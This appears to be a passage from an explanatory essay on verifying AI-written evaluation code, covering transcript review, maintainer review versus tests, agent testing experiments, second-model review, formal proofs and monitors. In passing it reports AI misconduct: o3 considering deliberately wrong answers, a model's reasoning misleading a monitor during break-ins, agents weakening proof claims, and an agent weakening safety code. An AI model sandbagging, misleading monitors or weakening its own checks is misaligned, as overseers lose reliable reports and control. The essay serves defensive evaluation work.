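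| A tool didn't work | Repeated error messages | On some benchmarks, half or more of the failed tasks involved tool errors |
| The scorer was wrong | A correct answer marked as a failure | A bug in METR's tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% |
| The model refused | A polite refusal, scored as inability | Some models stopped working on a task without explaining why |
| The model underperformed on purpose | Reasoning about why it should fail | OpenAI's o3 considered answering physics questions wrongly |

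The last two matter especially in tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and someone else may find a way to get it to.

Kirgis and colleagues tried the method on τ-bench's airline tasks, using logs from 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used language models to review the logs and assess whether each attempt should have passed, then checked the questionable tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a supposedly correct answer that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading.

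With those tasks removed, agents passed an average of 40.0% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 20.8%. Part of the rise is automatic, because removing tasks that nearly every agent fails raises the average. The search also began with failures, so it was much more likely to find false fails than false passes. Zhu and colleagues had already found false passes in the same benchmark, where an agent could pass 38% of the tasks by doing nothing.

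The number of logs a reader needs to check depends on the type of error. In the example with a true success rate of 30%, about 20% of the recorded passes are false, so a reader who checks 20 random passes will almost certainly find one. Only about 2% of the recorded failures are false, so 20 random failures would include a false one little more than a third of the time, and the reader would need to check about 100 for a 90% chance of finding one. In a test of dangerous abilities, it makes sense to start with the most suspicious failures, such as runs full of error messages or easy tasks that a strong model failed, because false fails are the bigger worry there.

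Large projects produce too many long logs for people to read, so models need to do much of the reading. Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to look for, writing rules for recognising it, and having people check a sample of the model's labels. They also warn that a log must include the agent's full instructions, because a reader can't tell whether an agent cheated without knowing what it was told to do.

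One objection is that the model reading the logs will make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a particular behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task. That is often true, but a log also contains the agent's own account of what it is doing, which can mislead the model reading it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its break-in cases, it found that the monitors would have missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems under attack as simulated.

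Reading logs often reveals faults that are hard to see in code. Wang and colleagues found that their auditing agent flagged 8.5% more tasks with major faults across eight benchmarks when it could also read records of earlier runs. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly before the break-ins were discovered.

For a builder who can't program, reading logs may be the most useful check available. But logs are less help in catching mistakes made after the run, such as averaging the scores incorrectly, or tests that measure the wrong thing. For a sycophancy test, Gringras at first chose questions that actually tested factual knowledge about AI. Even if the code had run perfectly and graded every answer correctly, the score would not have measured sycophancy.

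## Code that passes its tests but fails a maintainer's review

People can also look for errors by reading the code before anyone relies on its results. In open-source projects, maintainers do this when they decide whether to merge a proposed change. In a March 2026 study by METR, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. But skilled reviewers are scarce, and agents write code faster than people can read it.

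### Tests compared with maintainers

METR's *Research Update* describes a small comparison from August 2025 that used 18 tasks from two of the projects in METR's productivity trial. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none ready to merge. The four attempts that had passed their tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average.

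The 2026 study asked maintainers of the software to judge the code instead. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a change. According to the research group Epoch AI, one set of tests checks whether the change fixes the problem, and another checks whether everything that worked before still works.

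METR had four maintainers from three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, for example, METR reports 50%. Maintainers would have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests with this adjustment, and between a third and a half without it. The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as over-strict with the models' changes as with people's.

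The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their code than when tests did. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of this variation may reflect the reviewers' individual standards.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some changes didn't solve the problem properly, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. How often each reason came up varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing changes functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

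Whether the tests gave false passes therefore depends on the goal. A clumsy change that fixes the problem is a success if that is the only goal, but not if the project has to maintain the code. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict, because developers often write them to check one particular solution. METR found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one of 27 problems it checked, though it hadn't chosen those problems at random.

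Estimates of what AI can do depend greatly on whether success means passing the tests or passing a maintainer's review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on a problem that takes a person about 50 minutes, but for passing review, that time fell to about 8 minutes. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate this ability, but less sure of the exact figures, because the benchmark's problems don't vary much in length.

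The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that models can't satisfy a maintainer. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The review was somewhat artificial. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR told them that the changes had passed tests, which may have made them check less carefully for functional faults. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human solutions.

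The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with models from late 2026, which may do considerably better.

### What the tests didn't show

One change from the 2025 comparison passed all its tests but wasn't ready to merge. The task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them. This is harder than it sounds because a computer may store a single emoji as several characters.

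The agent's function passed all 26 tests, and METR judged that it did the same thing as the human version. But the agent wrote its own code for counting characters when the project already had a function for that. It also added unnecessary checks on the input, and its tests, documentation and formatting fell short of the project's standards. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

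A user wouldn't notice any of these problems today, but a maintainer has to think about later changes. If someone corrects the project's counting function, the agent's separate version won't change with it. In a library of evaluations, two copies of the code that cleans up answers could end up different, so that one evaluation accepts an answer that another rejects.

Another agent's change behaved differently from the human version. The function had to act on every item in a list, and the agent's version skipped empty slots that the human version included. The tests didn't cover empty slots, and METR couldn't tell from the instructions which behaviour was right.

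The way evaluation code handles missing answers could change a model's score. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right. It scores 45% if the code counts missing answers as failures and 75% if the code skips them. Tests written by someone who never thought about missing answers would pass either way, but an experienced reviewer might notice the choice and ask about it.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

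A maintainer often sees a change only after it is finished, but a developer working with an agent can step in earlier. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 professionals work with agents and surveyed 99 others.

Eleven of the 13 developers had something to design, and all 11 kept control of the plan. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a human-written plan. They also gave the agent work in small pieces, typically about two steps per instruction. One developer, who was improving a prototype for AI safety, set out a detailed plan and told the agent to do only the first step.

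Whether participants read the code depended on how well they knew the subject. Nine people working within their expertise reviewed every change. Three who had unfamiliar tasks let the agent write the code and didn't necessarily read it, though they watched its decisions and tested the results. The remaining participant wrote his own code.

The three who didn't always read the code were professional programmers, so they could have read it. A generalist building safety tools is often doing unfamiliar work too, and may not be able to read the code.

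The study may make professionals look more careful than they are, since people probably take more care when researchers are watching. Habits have also changed since the autumn of 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined a larger sample of 9,427 agent-written pull requests from 2025. It compared core developers, roughly the fifth who had contributed most to their projects, with peripheral developers, who contributed more occasionally.

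| | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of review comments | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Edited the agent's work before accepting it | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged without running any automatic checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

The comment figures cover only pull requests that had comments, and most didn't. Of the 6,819 that developers accepted, 1,501 had comments. The last row covers cases where the same person gave the agent its task and merged the result.

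Core developers were more careful on every measure, but both groups usually accepted the agent's work without changes. The difference in automatic checks may also be partly because some projects had no checks to run. Still, running existing checks takes no programming skill, so a generalist has little reason to skip them.

### More code than people can review

A field of generalists could rely on a few specialists to review everyone's code. Inspect Evals worked much like this, and it was short of reviewers by 2025. Companies with far more engineers have the same problem.

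*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its pull requests with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing that people no longer did.

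Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, and the researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is reassuring about faults that people notice. But developers don't reverse a change because of an error they haven't found, so a steady reversal rate would be much weaker evidence that a set of evaluations is sound.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. By then, the typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code. Reviewers may therefore be writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. This doesn't prove they pay less attention, since long but simple code may need fewer comments per line.

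AI-written code can also take more effort to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code.

Reviewers have begun to ration their attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. The respondents didn't reject AI-written pull requests on principle, but they wanted more than passing checks. They looked for a limited change, a reason for it, further evidence that it works, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to do the work the submitter left out.

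A generalist can supply some of this, for example by explaining what the score is meant to show and including some hand-graded answers. Maintaining the code is harder for someone who can't read it. Newcomers may also have more trouble getting their work accepted. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which one-time contributors had about 18% fewer of their changes merged than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

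### What reviewers miss

No 2026 study seems to measure what share of the faults in AI-written code human reviewers find. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an older study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that found 54% of reviews missed bugs in the code they approved. The Mozilla study predates coding agents, but it shows that reviewers often missed bugs even in code written by people.

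Knowing that AI wrote the code may not help reviewers much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no closer reading. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure whether participants found them, so it isn't clear whether the extra time was useful.

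Some agent-written changes pass review without doing what they were meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged performance fixes written by coding agents. Eighteen delivered the intended improvement, but nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so passing them didn't show that the fix had achieved anything. A reviewer could have discovered this by running the tests on the old code.

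These figures leave out the bad fixes that reviewers stopped, so they don't measure what share of bad fixes reviewers catch. Reviewers also disagree about what to stop, as METR's test with the human solutions showed.

Missing code is especially easy to overlook because reviewers mostly read the lines that changed. For example, every line of a scorer may be correct, but the scorer may have no rule for a run that times out. Someone writing it by hand might have asked how to score that run, much as writing a login function by hand prompts questions about security.

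### Concentrating review on what decides the result

One way to deal with the shortage of specialists is to have them read only the parts of a project that matter most. An evaluation's result depends mainly on its tasks and answer key, the scorer, the limits on attempts and time, and the code that excludes runs or averages scores, and much less on the code that draws the charts. If the important parts take up 100 lines of a 2,000-line project, a specialist can study them closely in the time it would take to skim the whole project.

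Research on ordinary software supports this approach. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested automated reviewers on known bugs and recommends putting more human and automated effort into complex changes. The study of the company's 802 developers recommends deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. For an evaluation, a simple rule would be to require a specialist's approval for any change to the scorer or the answer key.

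A specialist who reads only the scorer can miss problems, because code far from the scorer can also change a result. In Gringras's experiment, for example, the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options before the model answered. Someone therefore still has to read the logs.

Agents also sometimes do more than they're asked, such as rewriting whole sections of code, according to eight of the 13 professionals whom Huang and colleagues watched. An agent asked to fix a chart might therefore change the scorer too. Keeping the scorer in a separate file helps, because even someone who can't read code can see which files an agent has changed.

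Reviewers can also focus on whether the people responsible for the code understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for leading AI companies, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks its developers to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company has to pause any release that depends on that work until they can. Nobody has tried these audits yet.

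A modest number of random audits could expose a widespread problem. If developers couldn't explain a quarter of their work, nine audits would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one piece they couldn't explain. If they couldn't explain one piece in twenty, reaching the same chance would take about 45 audits.

A lighter version might suit a collection such as the Inspect Evals register. A specialist could pick listed evaluations at random and ask each author how the scorer treats a refusal, a blank answer and a run that times out. Authors could answer without reading code, but only if they had asked the agent about these cases and checked some examples.

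## Tests, second models and proofs as checks on AI-written code

Automated checks can run on every change, however fast agents write code, so they could make up for some of the shortage of reviewers. Agents can now write tests, review each other's work and prove mathematically that a program meets a specification (a statement of what the program should do). But all of these checks compare the program with someone's idea of correct behaviour, so a faulty program can pass them all if that idea is wrong.

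### What each check can establish

| Check | What a pass shows | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Example-based tests | The program gives the expected output on the inputs tried | The right output for each input |
| Property-based tests | The program never broke a stated rule on many random inputs | A rule, and a source of realistic inputs |
| Mutation testing | The tests notice small faults planted in the code | A decision about each fault the tests miss |
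| Review by a second model | The model reported no fault | A request, and ideally a description of what the code is for |
| Formal proof | The program meets its specification on every input the specification covers | A precise specification |

Some scorers find the chosen letter in a model's reply and compare it with the answer key. An example-based test might give such a scorer the reply "The answer is B" and the key "B", and expect a pass. Whoever writes the test has to know the right verdict, and software researchers call this the oracle problem (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026, *FlowCheck*). Some test generators avoid the problem by basing the expected output on what the program already does, but if the scorer is wrong, those tests expect the wrong verdict.

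In a property-based test, the author states a rule and a tool checks it on many random inputs, so nobody has to work out the correct output for each one. Two rules for this scorer might be that an empty reply never passes and that a blank line at the end of a reply never changes the verdict. But a scorer that fails every reply obeys both rules, so the author also needs a rule about what should pass. Realistic replies with small random changes would test the scorer better than random strings of characters, which it would nearly always reject because they almost never contain an answer.

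In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the engineer Dan Luu argues that random tests find bugs far more efficiently than hand-written ones. His former employer, the chip designer Centaur, used about 1,000 machines to generate and run tests, and had almost no hand-written tests and no routine code review. He says it shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year. But Luu thinks Centaur's full-time test engineers probably mattered most, and a generalist working with a coding agent doesn't have such engineers.

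Mutation testing plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. A tool might change the number of attempts a model gets from three to four, then rerun the tests. If they still pass, none of them checks the limit. This helps people who can't judge tests by reading them, because they get a list of the faults that the tests missed. But the tool can only alter code that exists, so it won't reveal that a scorer has no rule for a run that times out. The tests may also catch every planted fault but require behaviour that was wrong from the start.

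### Thirty ways to ask for better tests

In September 2026, Luu published an experiment on whether a short instruction is enough to make agents test well. Each agent ran GPT-5.6 Sol and had to implement the compression format Zstd in the programming language Rust. Luu tried 26 versions of the prompt. One had no testing instructions, one said "make no mistakes", and most of the others named a technique or tool. Four more versions supplied a "skill", a file of instructions for the agent to consult. Luu ran each version 80 times at each of two effort levels and measured how often the finished program passed every hidden test.

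No testing instruction led to much better results than the rest, and agents given none performed well above average. Luu then looked at what the agents had done.

| Instruction | What happened in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Use QuickCheck, a property-based testing tool | 63 runs tested only one rule |
| Use fuzzing (feed the program random inputs) | 10 runs generated random inputs with a realistic structure, and half of those found real bugs |
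| Compare separate implementations | No run built two full versions, and some agents wrote the same bug twice |
| Use mutation testing | Agents rarely did it |
| Audit the code afterwards | 152 runs did so, and 151 of them reported a fault and changed the code |
| Use Kani, which can prove things about Rust code | One run found a bug that wasn't trivial |

Agents told to use a particular technique mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a token use of it. Those told to use proof tools tended to prove things that had little to do with likely bugs. One proof merely concluded the three facts it had assumed. Agents told to write tests before code wrote twice as many tests but did worse than average.

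Luu's own skill, five short instructions that took him a couple of minutes to write, scored highest. It told agents to list the mistakes they were likely to make and to devise a check that would give a different result if they had made them. Zstd, for example, requires a program to read some data in the reverse of the order in which it was written. Many agents got this wrong, but their tests often used data that is the same in both directions, like the word "level", so the faulty code passed. A test of a scorer can have the same weakness. If the answer to every test question is B, the test will pass even when the scorer compares each reply with the answer key for the wrong question.

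It isn't clear that the skill worked for the reasons Luu intended. Agents almost never followed its advice to work out the result again from scratch, and one agent that had identified the reversed data as a risk still tested it with symmetrical data. Luu also warns against relying on the ranking. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than no instructions, although the agents behaved the same in both cases.

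Two groups told to do property-based testing also scored well above average. Both ended up using a tool called Proptest. Their tests were mostly poor, but Proptest sometimes helped by reducing a failing input to a simpler one. Auditing scored best at high effort but below average at medium effort, and it cost much more.

The experiment covers one model and one well-documented task, so other instructions might work better on other tasks. Still, it gives a non-expert little reason to expect much from typing "use property-based testing". Short requests did reduce vulnerabilities in the small replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, perhaps because an agent that knows a security rule only has to apply it. Good testing, by contrast, requires a series of choices about what could go wrong. Luu finds that agents improve quickly when he looks at their tests and types a few more sentences, but he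 knows what good tests look like, and a non-expert may not.

### A second model as reviewer

Asking another model to review the code takes the least knowledge of any of these checks, and it can work very well. A developer of dial9, a tool that records what Rust programs do as they run, asked Claude to pick out the trickiest functions in a proposed change and have a separate agent study each one. The review found a rare timing fault that could lose data, which the developer says he would have missed, and Claude wrote a test that exposed it.

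In the same project, an agent repeatedly failed to fix a much simpler timing fault, in which the program recorded some data as saved before saving it. The developer spotted this in about a minute. A model's success on one hard bug is therefore poor evidence that it will find the next one, even if the two look alike.

Vir and colleagues tested this kind of review by having an agent plant 30 faults in four small web applications, then asking Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro to find them, using three prompts of increasing detail. The best combination of model and prompt found 26 of the 30, and most found far fewer. The models were good at spotting a wrong value in one place but often missed faults that appeared only when two parts of the program interacted.

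Models given the most detailed prompt sometimes found a planted fault and then dismissed it. One shopping application failed to save a favourite item for customers on a certain plan. A model detected the failure but classified it as not a defect because the code currently put every customer on the free plan.

A reviewer that sees only the code has to guess what its author wanted. If a scorer skips blank answers, the reviewer may assume this is deliberate. The builder can reduce this risk by giving it a plain description of how the scorer should treat each kind of answer. The person who knows what the evaluation is for should write that description, not the coding agent.

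Checks can also raise false alarms, which a non-expert may be unable to tell from real bugs. Luu has had success asking several agents to reproduce an alleged bug independently and telling some of them to argue against it. He reports this from his own work and hasn't published a controlled test. Agreement among copies of one model is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share a blind spot.

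### How cheap proofs have become

Tests and reviews can miss a fault that occurs on only a few inputs. A formal proof covers every input, including edge cases that nobody thought to test (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). Someone writes the specification in a formal language, and a small, trusted program checks every step of the proof that the code meets it. For decades, such proofs took so much expert labour that few projects outside research used them. In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring them into ordinary software engineering.

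A few months earlier, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) had measured how well models could do the work. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for generating a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, in contrast to vibe coding. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks they tried in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus fill in many proof steps automatically, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof.

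The paper also reports that success at completing existing Dafny proofs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% counts a task as solved if any of the models solved it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model reached about 89%.

Those results are now out of date. In February 2026, Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *AlgoVeri*, tested models on 77 classical algorithms, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny. By November, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, had solved all 77 in Lean, using a freely downloadable model with no special training for the job to write both the programs and the proofs. At list prices, each task cost about nine cents on average, including failed attempts.

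Eureka also proved 188 of the 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark and showed that the remaining one was impossible as stated. Bursuc and colleagues used the same 189 specifications in 2025, but their models also had to write the programs, which Eureka was given.

Ordinary coding agents can also write proofs about software. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex without special proof tools on 100 proof tasks from real software projects. They solved between 93 and 100 of the tasks, for $68 to $157 per set of 100.

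Whole projects are harder to write and prove. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 multi-part projects, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The unfinished projects often needed a shared set of intermediate results that the agent never built. The test was in August and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5, so current agents may do better.

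Agents have done much larger work in mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, in September 2026 Claude took 11 days to complete the first computer-checked proof of the theorem, a job people had expected to take years. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as much as Lean's main library, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform for the proof.

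Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what Fermat's Last Theorem claims, and it fits on one line: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Most software has no such statement of what it should do. Agents can supply the 13 million lines cheaply, but for a new program someone still has to write that statement, which may take several pages.

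### What a proof leaves out

AI agents converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that the result meets a very clear specification: decompressing compressed data always returns the original. The proof ran to 32,000 lines, according to AI Engineer (2026). One version of the theorem applied only to data smaller than a gibibyte, a condition that the plain-English specification leaves out. In another version, which Lean's developers presented in June, the user sets the size limit (Lean, 2026).

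The sentence also leaves out a more basic requirement, that the compressor make files smaller. A "compressor" that did nothing would satisfy the sentence, because unchanged data is easy to restore.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes having Claude attack the converted library with 105 million random and malformed inputs. Claude found no memory faults in the proved code. But the inputs crashed the part that opens archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and exposed a serious memory fault in the software that runs all Lean programs. A proved scorer could likewise fail through the unproved code that loads the transcripts or through the system it runs on.

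A proof can also succeed because there is little to prove. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method of writing programs in Dafny. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those included no rule about what the output should be. For these programs, the verifier had confirmed, for example, that they would finish, but not that their output was right. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a rule that referred to a separate specification, which slightly understates the share with useful rules because a useful rule can also appear in the program itself.

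Even a rule that refers to the specification may be too weak. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns 0 meets the specification. When Vempaty and colleagues made every program refer to a written specification, 11.5% of the fully verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures, but faulty tests or errors in translating the programs into Rust could explain others.

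It is easy to leave a requirement out of a specification because it seems too obvious to state. In *P³* (2026), agents sometimes wrote programs that met the specification but were far too slow to use, because it had no speed requirement. An agent can also weaken the claim while writing the proof. Lwin gives the example of redefining "greatest" so that a number only has to belong to a set, not be at least as large as everything else in it. Lwin's system and Eureka both check that the agent has not changed the original statement.

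Agents are better at exposing specifications that demand too much than ones that demand too little. If no program can meet a specification, an agent may be able to prove that, as Eureka did with the last VERINA task. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), the strongest agents also found errors in benchmark specifications. A specification that demands too little can go unnoticed because it is easy to meet. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification is impossible or contradictory and report it, but acknowledge that this can't show whether a specification is the right one.

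### Errors that the checks share

Suppose a program has 100 faults and two independent checks each catch 80% of them. The first check leaves 20 and the second leaves 4. But if 30 of the 100 faults come from a specification that the author and both checkers misread in the same way, the checks catch none of those 30. They reduce the other 70 to about 3, so about 33 faults remain, roughly eight times as many as in the first case.

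More generally, if n is the number of faults, s the number that come from the shared misreading, c the share of the other faults that each check catches, and k the number of checks, then

faults left = s + (n − s)(1 − c)^k

A third check would reduce the number of faults from about 33 to 31. Further checks could not reduce it below 30, because 30 of the faults are misreadings of the specification. Someone who questioned the specification and found half of those misreadings would remove 15 faults.

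The 30% figure is invented, but agents do share errors. In Luu's experiment, some agents wrote the same bug into two versions meant to be compared, and others repeated their original mistake when they audited the code. Using a different model may help with faults that come from one model's tendencies, but it won't help when every model misinterprets an instruction in the same way or when the user's request was itself wrong.

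As tests, reviews and proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. If "measure how often the model refuses" leaves open whether a partial answer counts as a refusal, an agent can choose a meaning the researcher didn't intend, write a scorer for it, test the scorer thoroughly and prove it correct.

### Can a non-expert write a specification?

Formal specifications look like program code, so someone who can't read code can't check them either. FlowCheck, which Vir and colleagues published in October 2026, lets people state what they want from a web application by clicking on the application itself. The user selects a button and the parts of the page that should change, which fills in a sentence of the form "When I take this action, these update". The system turns that sentence into a formal rule and analyses the code to see whether the rule holds along every path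 the program could take.

In one example, a shopper enters a promotional code and sees "Discount applied!", but the total stays the same. The user's rule is that clicking "Apply" must update the total using that code. FlowCheck finds that the program changes only the message and reports a violation, without the user ever seeing the source code.

FlowCheck caught all 30 planted faults with no false alarms, and the best model caught 26. The comparison favours FlowCheck because the planted faults broke rules that it had been given, while the models had at most a list of features and a checklist. The researchers had already written those rules themselves, 14 to 21 for each application. The result shows that FlowCheck can reliably check a rule once someone has stated it, but not that users would think of the right rules. The researchers have yet to test it with users.

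The rules also cover only part of what can go wrong. Vir and colleagues collected 23 real failures from AI-built applications, and their language could fully express 11 of them. The language can require that the total depend on the promotional code, but it doesn't check the arithmetic, so a discount of 80% instead of 20% would pass. It also can't fully check applications built with popular frameworks such as React.

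So non-experts can probably state some useful requirements if they can describe them using things they see and understand. For someone building an evaluation, those are transcripts and verdicts. A biologist who can't write a formal definition of a correct answer can still say whether a particular reply should pass.

An agent could help by looking for replies on which two reasonable readings of the instructions disagree. For example, the instructions might not make clear whether "I can't say yes or no" passes when the target answer is "yes", or which answer counts when a model gives the right one and then retracts it. The biologist would decide these cases, and the decisions would become a written specification and a set of tests. This adapts the advice in Luu's skill, which is to find cases where a mistaken reading would give a different result, but nobody seems to have tested this adaptation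 on evaluations. The agent could still miss an ambiguity that the biologist would have noticed, so the biologist should also add cases from real transcripts.

### Scorers and monitors

In a scorer or monitor, some of the correct behaviour is a matter of fixed rules and some is a matter of judgement.

| Tool | Fixed rules | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Every run gets exactly one verdict; a run that times out counts as agreed; the average includes every run | Whether a reply is a refusal, or gives the right answer in unusual words |
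| Monitor | Every action reaches the monitor before it takes effect; if the monitor crashes, the action doesn't go ahead | Whether an action is deceptive or harmful |

Tests work well for checking the fixed rules, and for some rules it may be worth proving that the code follows them. If a monitor stands between a capable model and real systems, a proof that no action can bypass it would be valuable, though it would cover only the routes in the specification. A small practice evaluation rarely needs a proof. A few property-based tests, such as checking that the order of the questions doesn't change the score, would take much less work.

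No proof can settle what counts as deception. A specification could define deception as making a statement that contradicts the model's earlier reasoning, and an agent could prove that the monitor applies this definition perfectly. But because the definition is poor, the monitor would still flag a model that had honestly changed its mind and miss one that misled people with true statements.

For this part, people have to label examples and compare their labels with the tool's. They should first compare their labels with each other's, because if two experts often disagree about what a refusal is, the instructions need work before disagreements with the tool can be counted as its errors. When a language model does the grading, it may also give different verdicts on the same reply, so the builder should run it several times and report how often the verdict changes.

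Labelled examples can only estimate a monitor's error rate. If a monitor flags all 50 harmful actions in a test set, it could still miss up to about 6% of such actions (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). That limit holds only if the 50 examples resemble what the monitor will encounter in use, and a model trying to avoid detection may behave in ways that nobody put in the test set.

The builder should also keep the labelled examples, the specification and the tests where the coding agent can't change them, because an AI agent may weaken safety code it works on, as OpenAI reported in October 2026.
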